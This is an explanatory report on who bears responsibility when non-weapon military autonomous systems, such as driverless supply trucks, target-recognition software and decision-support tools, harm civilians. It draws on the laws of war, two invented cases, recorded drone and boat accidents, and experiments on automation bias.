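# Responsibility for civilian harm caused by military autonomous systems that are not weapons

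## What non-weapon military autonomy is and how it can harm civilians

Non-weapon military autonomy refers to military systems that perform tasks with little or no human input and that armed forces do not class as weapons. Examples include driverless supply vehicles, sensors that pick out objects by themselves, and software that helps staff officers plan. Although these systems do not fire anything, they can kill or injure civilians directly, as when a truck runs someone over, or indirectly, when people act on faulty output.

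Most government checks on military autonomy focus on weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires its parties to check the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, a process lawyers call an Article 36 review. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapon systems. People disagree about how far either one applies to a supply truck or a planning program, and about who should be held responsible for deaths when neither applies.

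### Three families of system

Supply robots are already routine in Ukraine. Ground robots there carried out 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks in one brigade are logistics or evacuation. The ministry's count does not separate self-driving robots from those steered remotely by soldiers. Soldiers probably steered most of them, since Khartiia, a corps with long experience of ground robots, made its first autonomous supply run only in October.

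Militarnyi described that run in *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Before the mission, a separate system travels the route and builds a three-dimensional model of the terrain with lidar, which measures distance by laser. During the run, cameras detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chooses the manoeuvres. The robot covered 93% of a 20-kilometre route this way, and the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. So "autonomous" in logistics means that a person sets the route and the speed for each stretch, and the machine steers around obstacles. The battalion's commander compared the operator's new job to a dispatcher's and hopes that one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles.

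Bidochko reports that Ukraine uses its robots mainly in the last stretch before the front line, where ordinary vehicles cannot safely go and few civilians are likely to remain. The US Army's plans suggest that its autonomous vehicles will use busier roads. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) described a programme to convert existing heavy trucks to drive in convoy, follow waypoints or take commands from a remote driver. The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics to supply the driving system and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Cargo aircraft are further along than trucks, and the US Army's *PM UAS awards production contract for Joint Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* (2026) announced a production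 order for self-flying delivery drones.

Sensing systems exist because drones, cameras and radars produce more footage than analysts can watch. In Ukraine, a detection program inside DELTA, the armed forces' combat information system, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The program is autonomous in that it selects what to mark on the screen before any person has studied the frame. Civilians have more to fear when it wrongly marks a tractor or a family car than when it misses a real target, and the ministry gives no rate for wrong markings. The program was trained on a collection of 5 million labelled battlefield frames, which developers also use to train software that steers drones in the last stage of an attack.

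A decision-support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information and proposes options to a human, who makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s and began as hand-built decision trees, but newer ones learn patterns from data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the work into describing, such as flagging a vehicle in an image; predicting, such as forecasting where enemy troops will move; and recommending, such as nominating a target. Some programs do only one of these.

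The leading American example is the Maven Smart System. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That may prevent much confusion, but it also leaves fewer independent systems for checking an answer. The autonomy in systems of this kind lies in sorting information, not in physical movement. The software selects which reports reach the user's screen and orders them, and the user then chooses from options that he or she did not draw up.

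A change of setting can move software across the line between non-weapon autonomy and autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, its targeting software selects a target and advises a person, who decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the same software executes the attack without waiting for a human decision.

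### Four routes to harm

In a direct accident, the machine itself does the damage, as when a truck hits a pedestrian or a cargo drone falls on a house. Only the brakes or a person watching can keep an error from causing injury. Wood and colleagues warn that software that plans flights and coordinates groups of aircraft, such as for aerial refuelling, may take too little account of civilian aircraft and people on the ground. They think simple limits on where and when the aircraft operate might solve the problem.

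Wrong information from decision-support software does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun treat this as a basic difference between decision support and autonomous weapons. The software may identify a civilian as a fighter. It may also fail to show that civilians are present, so that officers planning an attack on a real military target underestimate how many people will die. In principle a human catches both mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard. The ICRC warns that users under time pressure may approve the output without scrutiny. It also acknowledges that careful use can protect people, for example by collecting information about where civilians are. Information errors are at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

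Civilians can also be harmed without any strike. Soldiers at a checkpoint photograph a traveller, a face-recognition program compares the picture with a list of suspects, and a match leads to detention. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its face-recognition system, which it says draws on 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues describe the system's reliability as unclear. Even a good program will cause many wrongful stops when few of the people it scans are suspects. If 10,000 people pass a checkpoint, five of them are on the list, and the program wrongly matches one innocent traveller in a thousand, it will flag about ten innocent people. If it also catches all five suspects, about two-thirds of the people the soldiers stop will be innocent.

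The errors may also harm some groups more than others. Klonowska, a researcher with the Asser Institute for international law in The Hague, gives the example of recognition software that tends to misidentify certain women. The list of suspects may itself be wrong. Blanchard and Bruun describe programs that nominate people as targets because their daily movements resemble those of other suspects, and the same inference could put someone on an arrest list. The law on detention comes chiefly from the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 and human rights law, so rules about attacks do little to help someone wrongly held.

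The last way these systems can harm civilians is by causing a service to fail. Civilians in a war zone may depend on an army for water, fuel, food or medical evacuation, above all under occupation. A planning program that underestimates a town's needs can hurt people far from any weapon, and so can a maintenance program that misses a failing pump. Wood and colleagues explain that maintenance software is prone to such oversights because data is often lost when equipment fails catastrophically, so the software learns mainly from equipment that survived. Programs that learn from past records also adapt poorly when an enemy changes the conditions. Harm of this sort is hard to trace, because few people investigating a death in a hospital without power will think to check the generator's maintenance schedule.

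### The laws of war

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, protect civilians from attack through three main rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids them to strike a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, which can mean choosing another weapon or time, or calling off the attack. The ICRC holds that these rules govern any use of force, with or without AI.

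However, the rules mostly concern attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. That definition covers a missile strike on a wrongly identified car but not, at least on an ordinary reading, a truck that fails to brake for a pedestrian. The treaty also contains a wider duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which plausibly include hauling supplies for an army at war. But that duty is general and does not specify, for example, how fast a driverless truck may go through a village.

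Another distinction, between a weapon and a means or method of warfare, affects which systems lawyers must review before use. Klonowska notes that states' definitions of a weapon mostly cover objects intended to cause direct harm to people or damage to things. The treaty leaves "means" and "methods" undefined, and the scope of Article 36 depends heavily on how lawyers read them. On an older reading, the means is a weapon's design and the method is its expected use. A newer reading follows Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces and argued in 2003 that means include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Mine-clearing vehicles would qualify. On this reading, methods are ways of fighting, including illegal tactics such as starving civilians.

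### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility links a person or institution to an outcome through something they did or a duty they neglected. Accountability is the obligation to answer to someone, such as an investigator, a superior or a parliament, and to face consequences if the answer is poor. Liability means that a court can convict the person or order a payment.

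Each can exist without the others. A general may have to explain a strike to a parliament even if nobody broke the law. An employer may owe damages for a driver's mistake without having done anything wrong. An engineer who kept quiet about a defect may bear heavy moral responsibility but never be questioned about it. International lawyers, however, use "state responsibility" to mean a state's liability for breaches of international law that are attributable to it.

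### Two invented cases

The two cases below are fictional, and their facts stay the same so that each legal mechanism can be applied to the same events. In both, an army is fighting another state's forces on the territory of an ally that invited it in. Nobody intends to harm civilians. The army's purchasing office classed neither system as a weapon and sent neither for weapons review. The cases don't specify the army's nationality, because Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces and Additional Protocol I binds only its parties, which do not include the United States.

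The supply truck is a heavy, unarmed military vehicle fitted with a driverless kit. At dusk it is carrying water and rations to a depot 30 kilometres behind the front, following waypoints at 50 kilometres an hour. Two parents and their two children are walking along a village road. The truck's sensors detect them, but its software classes them as roadside bushes, and the truck hits and kills all four without braking. The supervisor, at a base 60 kilometres away, is watching four trucks at once. The video link to this one failed 20 seconds before the collision. An emergency stop works over a separate radio channel, but the supervisor is following the unit's instructions to wait one minute for the picture to return.

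A surveillance drone carries a camera and recognition software but no weapon. It films a civilian car in a contested district, with three people inside and irrigation pipes on the roof. The software labels the car a military vehicle with rockets. Its confidence score is 61%, but the display does not show this. An analyst passes the label to a strike commander, who approves an attack. The crew of an armed aircraft sees long objects on the car's roof, fires, and kills all three civilians.

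| Part played | The supply truck | The surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Built it | A private company. In its tests the truck missed pedestrians at dusk in 3 of 200 trials. The company reported this to the army and advised against dusk driving near people. | A private company. In its tests the software labelled 2% of civilian vehicles as military, and 11% of those with loads on the roof. The company reported both figures to the army. |
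| Bought it | The army's purchasing office. It read the test report, did not pay for a fix, and approved the truck only for closed military routes. | The army's purchasing office. It read both figures but put only the 2% in the user manual. It had the company remove confidence scores to keep the display simple. |
| Fielded it | The commander of a supply battalion. She knew of the closed-route limit but had not seen the test results behind it. She knew that people lived along the road and had read a report of a near miss there a week earlier. She used the road because shelling had closed the usual route. | The commander of an intelligence unit. He knew the 2% figure but not the 11%. His standing order required a second source before a strike "when time allows". |
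| Supervised it | A soldier with two days' training. He knew that video links often failed. He knew of neither the closed-route limit nor the test results. | An analyst with six video feeds. She knew that the software made mistakes. She did not enlarge the image, sought no second source, and did not mention that the label came from software. |
| Relied on it | Soldiers at the depot, who were waiting for the water. They knew nothing about the route or the software. | The strike commander and the aircrew. All of them believed that an analyst had identified the car. The commander also knew that it posed no immediate threat and that the drone could watch it for ten more minutes. |

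### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. Makers and operators cannot fully predict a machine that learns, so nobody meets this condition for some of its actions. Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. *Killer Robots* (2007), by Robert Sparrow, extended the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmer cannot foresee the weapon's choices, the commander does not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so using such weapons would be unethical. The main reply is that people still choose to build and field the machine. They may not foresee a particular error, but they can know that the machine will make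 errors, often at roughly what rate. The ICRC takes a similar position on the law, saying that "humans – not machines – remain legally responsible" for decisions to use force.

The reply looks strong in the supply truck case, because the company had measured the fault and the battalion commander broke a limit that she knew about. But the company did not know about the village, and the commander did not know about the fault at dusk. The surveillance drone is even less like Sparrow's weapon, since humans made every decision that led to the shot, though the strike commander and the crew wrongly believed that a person had already identified the car. In both cases it is easy to find people who contributed, but much less clear that any one of them did enough, knowing enough, to be guilty of a crime. Command responsibility, a commander's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates,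 applies only if there was such a crime.

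## Accidents with unarmed vehicles, boats and aircraft

Unarmed military drones have killed at least two people by accident: a woman in Kinshasa in 2006 and an engineer near Incheon, South Korea, in 2012. Neither is a clear case of autonomy killing a civilian, because the Kinshasa drone lost its engines while a crew was flying it by remote control, and the cause of the Incheon crash remains in dispute. Faulty automation brought down several other aircraft, with no reported injuries. Most of the evidence concerns aircraft, because armed forces have flown large drones for decades and are only starting to put driverless trucks on roads.

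### Two deaths

On 3 October 2006 a Belgian B-Hunter, a camera drone serving with a European Union force, took off from an airport in Kinshasa. Both engines failed when it was five or six metres up, and it glided about a kilometre before crashing on a boulevard and killing a woman. FlightGlobal described this as probably the first time a military drone had accidentally killed a civilian. A spokesman for the force said the crash had also injured two children, according to AFP's *EU drone crashes in Kinshasa, one dead* (2006). Belgium suspended flights but resumed them after an initial review, while investigators were still trying to explain how both engines had failed at once. According to FlightGlobal's *Belgian B-Hunters damaged, but no link with fatal crash*, an EU report attributed the crash to a "technical failure", a phrase that does not identify who was responsible.

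On 10 May 2012, a small unmanned helicopter, the Schiebel S-100, lost its GPS signal in Incheon and some minutes later crashed into its own control van, killing an engineer from the Austrian manufacturer and injuring the two remote pilots. Police said the team was testing it for South Korea's military, according to sUAS News' *Schiebel S-100 crash kills engineer in South Korea* (2012). North Korea had been jamming GPS in the area for nearly two weeks. Schiebel blamed the pilots, pointing out that the helicopter carried backup sensors for navigating without GPS. The company said the engineer was not at the controls, according to sUAS News' *New Scientist* (2012). Schiebel may be right, but it had an obvious interest in blaming the pilots, and AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming* (2012) reported that the data recorders had burned.

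### Crashes that began with automation

The K-MAX was an unmanned helicopter that carried cargo for US Marines in Afghanistan. On 5 June 2013, one crashed while making a delivery near Camp Leatherneck. It was flying to a set location without a pilot's input, a Marine spokesman said in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). A Marine lieutenant commanded the mission, and contractors from Lockheed operated the aircraft remotely. They expected a headwind, but the helicopter met a tailwind, and the 2,000-pound load hanging beneath it began to swing. sUAS News' *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (2014) reported that the contractors tried to turn the helicopter into the wind, but the swinging grew worse until it crashed on the landing zone. Investigators found that the helicopter could not recover on its own because of "its insufficient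 programming". UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan* reported that their recommendations included better communication with observers on the ground and more training on swinging loads.

Britain's Watchkeeper, an unarmed army surveillance drone, crashed twice near Aberporth in Wales after opposite errors in its landing system. On 16 October 2014, the system registered a landing while the drone was still on approach and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper touched down too far along the runway and the system failed to register the landing. It aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing point, Forces News reported. A school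 less than a mile away was holding its sports day at the time.

Investigators of a Watchkeeper drone crash concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", according to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*. This seems fair in a narrow sense, since the drone might have flown a safe circuit if the pilot had not cut the engine. But the pilot faced that choice only because the drone's computer had misread a landing and made it take off again. Anyone using such a report to assign responsibility would need to look well beyond the stated cause.

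Another Watchkeeper stalled and fell into the sea on 3 February 2017 after moisture in an airspeed sensor caused its automated flight system to malfunction. Investigators strongly criticised Thales, the company operating the drone, according to Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea*. The former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", Janes reported. Britain bought 54 of the drones and has since scrapped the fleet. Drone Wars' *Watchkeeper drones scrapped* lists eight crashes between 2014 and 2022.

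### The US Navy's drone boats

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

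The next month, an autonomous boat stalled during a Navy test off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, cited a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. When one company builds a boat and another supplies the software that steers it, each can plausibly blame the other for an accident.

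After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. Officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the pause was a penalty. The Navy had also dismissed the admiral in charge of buying drone boats, citing a loss of confidence after its inspector general upheld a complaint. Reuters did not link that complaint to the accidents.

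Saronic built one of the boats in the July collision. A year later, according to Janes, US forces used three of the company's Corsair boats to attack an Iranian naval base, weeks after other Corsairs had helped rescue a helicopter crew. Software faults in an unarmed boat therefore deserve weapons reviewers' attention too, because an armed version may soon follow.

### Near misses

On 3 April 2014 a Shadow, a 375-pound reconnaissance drone, crashed beside an elementary school in Jonestown, Pennsylvania, just after the final bell. It barely missed the building, tumbled past the playground and hit a passing car, but hurt nobody. An analyst at the Army National Guard Bureau said it had been "flying exactly where it was supposed to" when it malfunctioned, and that Shadows often flew over the school on their way to land. *Crashes mount as military flies more drones in US* (2014), a Washington Post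 investigation reprinted in West Hawaii Today, shows that people had approved a flight path on which a malfunction could endanger children, but it does not identify the fault or any connection it had to autonomy.

Ten years earlier, a German Luna reconnaissance drone had passed metres beneath the wing of an Ariana Afghan Airlines Airbus over Kabul, according to Flying's *Near Collision Between Drone and Airbus A300*. The airliner was carrying about 100 people. Its wake turbulence knocked the 88-pound drone out of control, and the drone crashed. The accident report classified the drone's video as secret, AVweb reported, and the incident drew wide attention only in 2013, after Der Spiegel covered the leaked footage.

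A similar encounter took place on 18 February 2026 at Cologne/Bonn Airport, where the German armed forces were training soldiers to counter drones. Their small quadcopter came within 9 metres horizontally and 28 metres vertically of a Boeing 737 that was landing. The drone's remote pilot climbed to avoid a collision. According to Airways, air traffic control had approved the exercise, and its leader had asked for warnings about helicopters. Nobody had arranged to keep airliners away, and two controllers read the written approval as allowing airliners to land normally. Autonomy played no part, but a similar misunderstanding could arise between an army sending out driverless trucks and the road authority.

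### How a driverless vehicle fails

A driverless truck's sensors collect data, perception software turns the data into a list of objects, and planning software chooses a path and speed. The steering and brakes carry out the plan. This cycle repeats many times a second, and a supervisor can watch and intervene over a radio link. A serious accident often requires failures at several of these points, so several people have a chance to prevent it.

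Perception software can miss a pedestrian or detect one and apply the wrong label. The planner uses the label to predict movement, so if a pedestrian is labelled as a bush, the vehicle may not slow down in case they step into the road. Software can also misjudge the vehicle's own state, as it did when the British Army's Watchkeeper drone registered a landing while still in the air. The best chance to prevent such errors is before deployment, when a test engineer can measure how often a truck misses people and the official who approves it can keep it off roads where people walk. Once the truck is moving, a supervisor can correct a wrong label only if they notice it in time.

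Planning can fail even when perception works, if the designers did not provide for the situation. The K-MAX's program could not cope with a tailwind and a swinging load. A truck might drive through a village at full speed because nobody had set a lower limit there. Either the developer who chooses the default speeds or the officer who draws the route could prevent this. They could also require the truck to slow to walking pace whenever it cannot confidently identify something near the road. That would protect people even when perception is poor, but a convoy that often slows down is an easier target.

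When communications fail, a vehicle relies on the response its designers programmed. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout helicopter drone in Maryland. The drone should have followed a programmed route, but a software fault prevented this and it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington. Commanders were preparing to send fighter jets when controllers regained the link. A truck has an easier fallback than a helicopter because it can stop, but whoever writes the rule for lost links decides whether it will.

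Backup controls can cause accidents. Commanders worried about losing the control link had required a second control station for test flights of the Predator, a drone that can carry missiles, at a New Mexico air base. In July 2010, a crew member in the second station hit a switch and took control without realising it. The throttle there was set high, so the drone sped off the runway and through a fence into a cornfield.

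Human takeover is the last safeguard, but it works poorly at speed. If a supervisor needs five seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press the stop button, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres before the brakes engage. In the supply truck case, the supervisor was instructed to wait a minute for the video to return, and at that speed a truck would travel more than 800 metres unwatched. He could have pressed the button earlier, but whoever wrote that instruction had told him not to. He was also watching four vehicles, and even a pilot controlling one aircraft can react too late. After a Reaper drone crashed on a California test flight in 2010, its pilot told investigators that he "just couldn't get there in time, not mentally".

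A civilian accident supports the same concern. In August 2024 a pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran over a small drone boat that a US government science agency was using to collect water samples. The drone was holding its position automatically while its pilot monitored it passively from shore. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board judged this monitoring insufficient for an area with so many pleasure boats.

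### Who answered for the accidents

When anyone was criticized, it was usually a company or ministry. One exception was the pilot of a Global Hawk, a very large surveillance drone, that crashed in Maryland in June 2012. Investigators blamed a faulty steering mechanism, but a Navy commander also faulted the pilot, a contractor, for failing to follow emergency protocols and recommended a thorough review of the pilot's contract. The pilot had changed the planned route, which crossed a town, to avoid taking "a sick airplane over populated areas". West Hawaii Today does not specify whether the commander counted this detour among the failures.

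Safety investigators often have no mandate to decide who is guilty or who should pay. The German bureau examining the Cologne near miss says its work is not meant to establish blame or liability. This encourages witnesses to be frank, but victims and prosecutors may need a separate inquiry. Sometimes even the responsible state is unclear. In March 2022 an old Soviet-made reconnaissance drone crossed several borders and crashed in Zagreb, and both Russia and Ukraine denied responsibility. Drone Wars' *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after 2021 crash* notes signs that such drones were being used as missiles, so this one may have been carrying a warhead.

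### Why so little is public

The best-known count comes from the Washington Post, which found 418 major crashes of US military drones between 2001 and 2014, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Its reporters had to obtain more than 50,000 pages of records through freedom of information requests. They found no deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014). The deaths in Kinshasa and Incheon do not contradict this finding because neither accident involved a US military drone. However, the count includes both armed and unarmed aircraft and provides little information about autonomy.

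It also leaves many accidents out. For crashes inside the United States, the armed forces released records only where the damage reached about $2 million. They withheld details of less costly crashes and near misses. The released records yielded 47 cases from 2001 to 2013, and the Post added two from early 2014. The Pentagon gives accident data to the civilian aviation regulator on condition that the regulator keeps it private, and the Navy refused to release its report on the runaway Fire Scout. The US Air Force stopped updating its public accident data in 2021, according to Drone Wars. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) gives Navy totals of 16 aviation and 11 ship accidents in the most serious class in fiscal 2026, a ten-year high, but those totals do not show how many of the craft were uncrewed.

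Britain has sometimes been more open. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019), on a crash in March 2017, explains that it was published partly to inform the public. But the ministry refused to update Drone Wars on a Reaper that had crashed in 2021, and released the information only after an appeal. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how jamming brings down a drone would help an enemy, but that reason is less convincing for an accident during a tow in a Californian harbour. The NTSB published a full report and six recommendations on the Lake Erie collision, while the Navy answered questions about its capsized support boat with a short statement. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, relies on a single news article for its entry on the capsizing.

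The evidence is weakest for ground vehicles. Ukraine's monthly totals cover robot missions, not injuries, and few civilians or reporters are likely to be present where most of the robots work. The US Army's driverless trucks are still prototypes. A lack of known civilian deaths would therefore be weak evidence that such vehicles will drive safely through villages.

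## How errors in sensing and decision-support software lead to strikes on civilians

Several people usually handle the output of targeting software before anyone fires, whereas a driverless truck can hit a pedestrian seconds after its software makes a mistake. Any of these people could stop a mistaken strike, but each tends to work from a summary of the previous person's work, and the summaries often leave out the reasons for doubt.

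### From sensor to strike

Armies organise targeting differently and may repeat or skip steps, but the process starts with collecting information. Cameras, radars and listening devices turn light, echoes and radio signals into images, tracks and recordings. An image may be blurred or months old, and a camera overhead may not show who is sitting in a car. Later steps cannot restore what the sensor missed, and they can hide flaws in the data, for example by dropping the date from an old image. Outdated intelligence is one of the issues in the Minab school strike.

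Labelling software reports the category and location of an object in an image, usually with a confidence score. Someone has to choose the minimum score at which a label appears on the screen. With a low threshold, the software finds more military vehicles but also mislabels more civilian vehicles as military. In the surveillance drone case, the display hid the score of 61%, so the analyst saw the same label she would have seen at 99%.

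Data fusion combines labels with other material, such as intercepted calls and radar tracks, into a single record of each object. Wood and colleagues give the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Fusion can correct mistakes if the sources err independently, but the fused record may not show whether they do. If two sensors each mislabel 2% of civilian cars and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4 cars in 10,000. But if the second source is a report that someone wrote after seeing the first sensor's label, the two will agree every time and the error rate will still be 2%.

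In target nomination, software or an officer compares these records with the commander's priorities and produces a list of proposed targets, sometimes with an estimate of civilian casualties. A wrong label can make a civilian car look like a lawful target and its passengers look like fighters, so the estimate of civilian deaths may be zero. Qalyoen, in a student thesis on bias in these systems, concludes that they can shape a decision without making it, through the information they present and how they present it.

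An analyst then confirms or rejects the nomination. This check is probably the best chance to catch a wrong label, if the analyst returns to the original images and looks for other evidence. An analyst who reads only the software's summary can judge whether it makes sense but cannot verify it.

If a military lawyer is involved, they advise whether the attack would be lawful based on a file describing the target, the expected military advantage and the likely civilian harm. The lawyer can ask for better evidence but usually did not collect any. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that people who cannot see how unreliable an output is end up applying the law to an account of events they cannot test. The lawyer may therefore give advice that would be correct if a truck were carrying rockets, when it is actually carrying irrigation pipes.

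Finally, a commander reads the file and the advice and approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. Approval also affects what the crew expects to see. The aircrew in the drone case looked at the car themselves, which could have been an independent check. But they believed an analyst had already identified it as military, and the pipes on the roof fitted that belief.

Because errors can enter at many points, *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that attackers must take precautions to verify targets at every stage, including precautions that do not depend on the human operator. For instance, a designer could prevent software from nominating any vehicle as a target if only one sensor has identified it.

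### Why most flags can be wrong

The human check matters because software can be right about 98% of civilian vehicles and still flag more civilian vehicles than military ones. In a hypothetical case, software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. That gives 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian. This happens because civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones, just as innocent people greatly outnumber targets when face recognition is used at a checkpoint.

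| Human check | Military vehicles on the list | Civilian vehicles on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Hurried: removes 30% of false flags | 95 | about 139 | 59% |
| Careful: removes 80% of false flags | 95 | about 40 | 29% |

Even the careful check leaves about 40 civilian vehicles on the list. The table also assumes that analysts never reject a real target. If careful analysts also rejected a fifth of the military vehicles, 76 of those would remain and the civilian share of the list would rise to 34%.

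The share of false flags depends as much on where the software is used as on the software itself. Near the front, perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles would be military. The same program would then produce 950 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only 16% of its flags would be wrong before any check. An army that came to trust the software there and then used it over a quiet town would get a much higher share of false flags from the same code.

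The error rate also depends on the kind of vehicle. In the drone case, the company's tests found that the software mislabelled 11% of civilian vehicles with loads on the roof as military. If 10,000 such vehicles included 100 military ones, and the software still caught 95 of those, 92% of its flags would be wrong. An analyst relying on the 2% figure in the user manual could not have known how unreliable a flag was for a car carrying pipes. Armies do not attack every flagged vehicle, but the share of wrong flags indicates how much an analyst should initially doubt each one.

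### Experiments on automation bias

Whether a real check is careful or hurried depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. Many researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept that advice too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn developed a widely used test of whether people trust software's advice too much or too little. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right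 or wrong at random. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with the most knowledge and experience were less likely to. The survey could not show whether soldiers behave like the public.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, according to estimates from the paper's statistical model.

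Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that future officers pay attention to evidence of reliability. It also suggests that the army in the drone case withheld useful information by having the confidence scores removed.

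The comparison between the cadets and the public cannot show that military training caused the difference in their results. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later, when chatbots had become familiar. They were also better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with the public's 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey, and officers who make many decisions in a day work under different conditions. The test could detect whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they failed to notice something the software had missed.

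Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of trials for both groups. That figure is hard to take literally because only about half of the trials included correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. It probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. In the first of its two experiments, 135 participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, each marked for about two-thirds of a second as containing enemies or civilians. They had to remember how one of the images was marked, hear a humanoid robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the trials. When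 it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. Those who reversed had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not, and they were no surer afterwards.

Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce military procedure. Their participants had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst can often enlarge an image or ask for another source. The reliance on memory may explain much of the difference between their results and those from West Point, where the cadets could see the features that gave the answer. This explanation also fits experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre, in which AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted what they could perceive directly.

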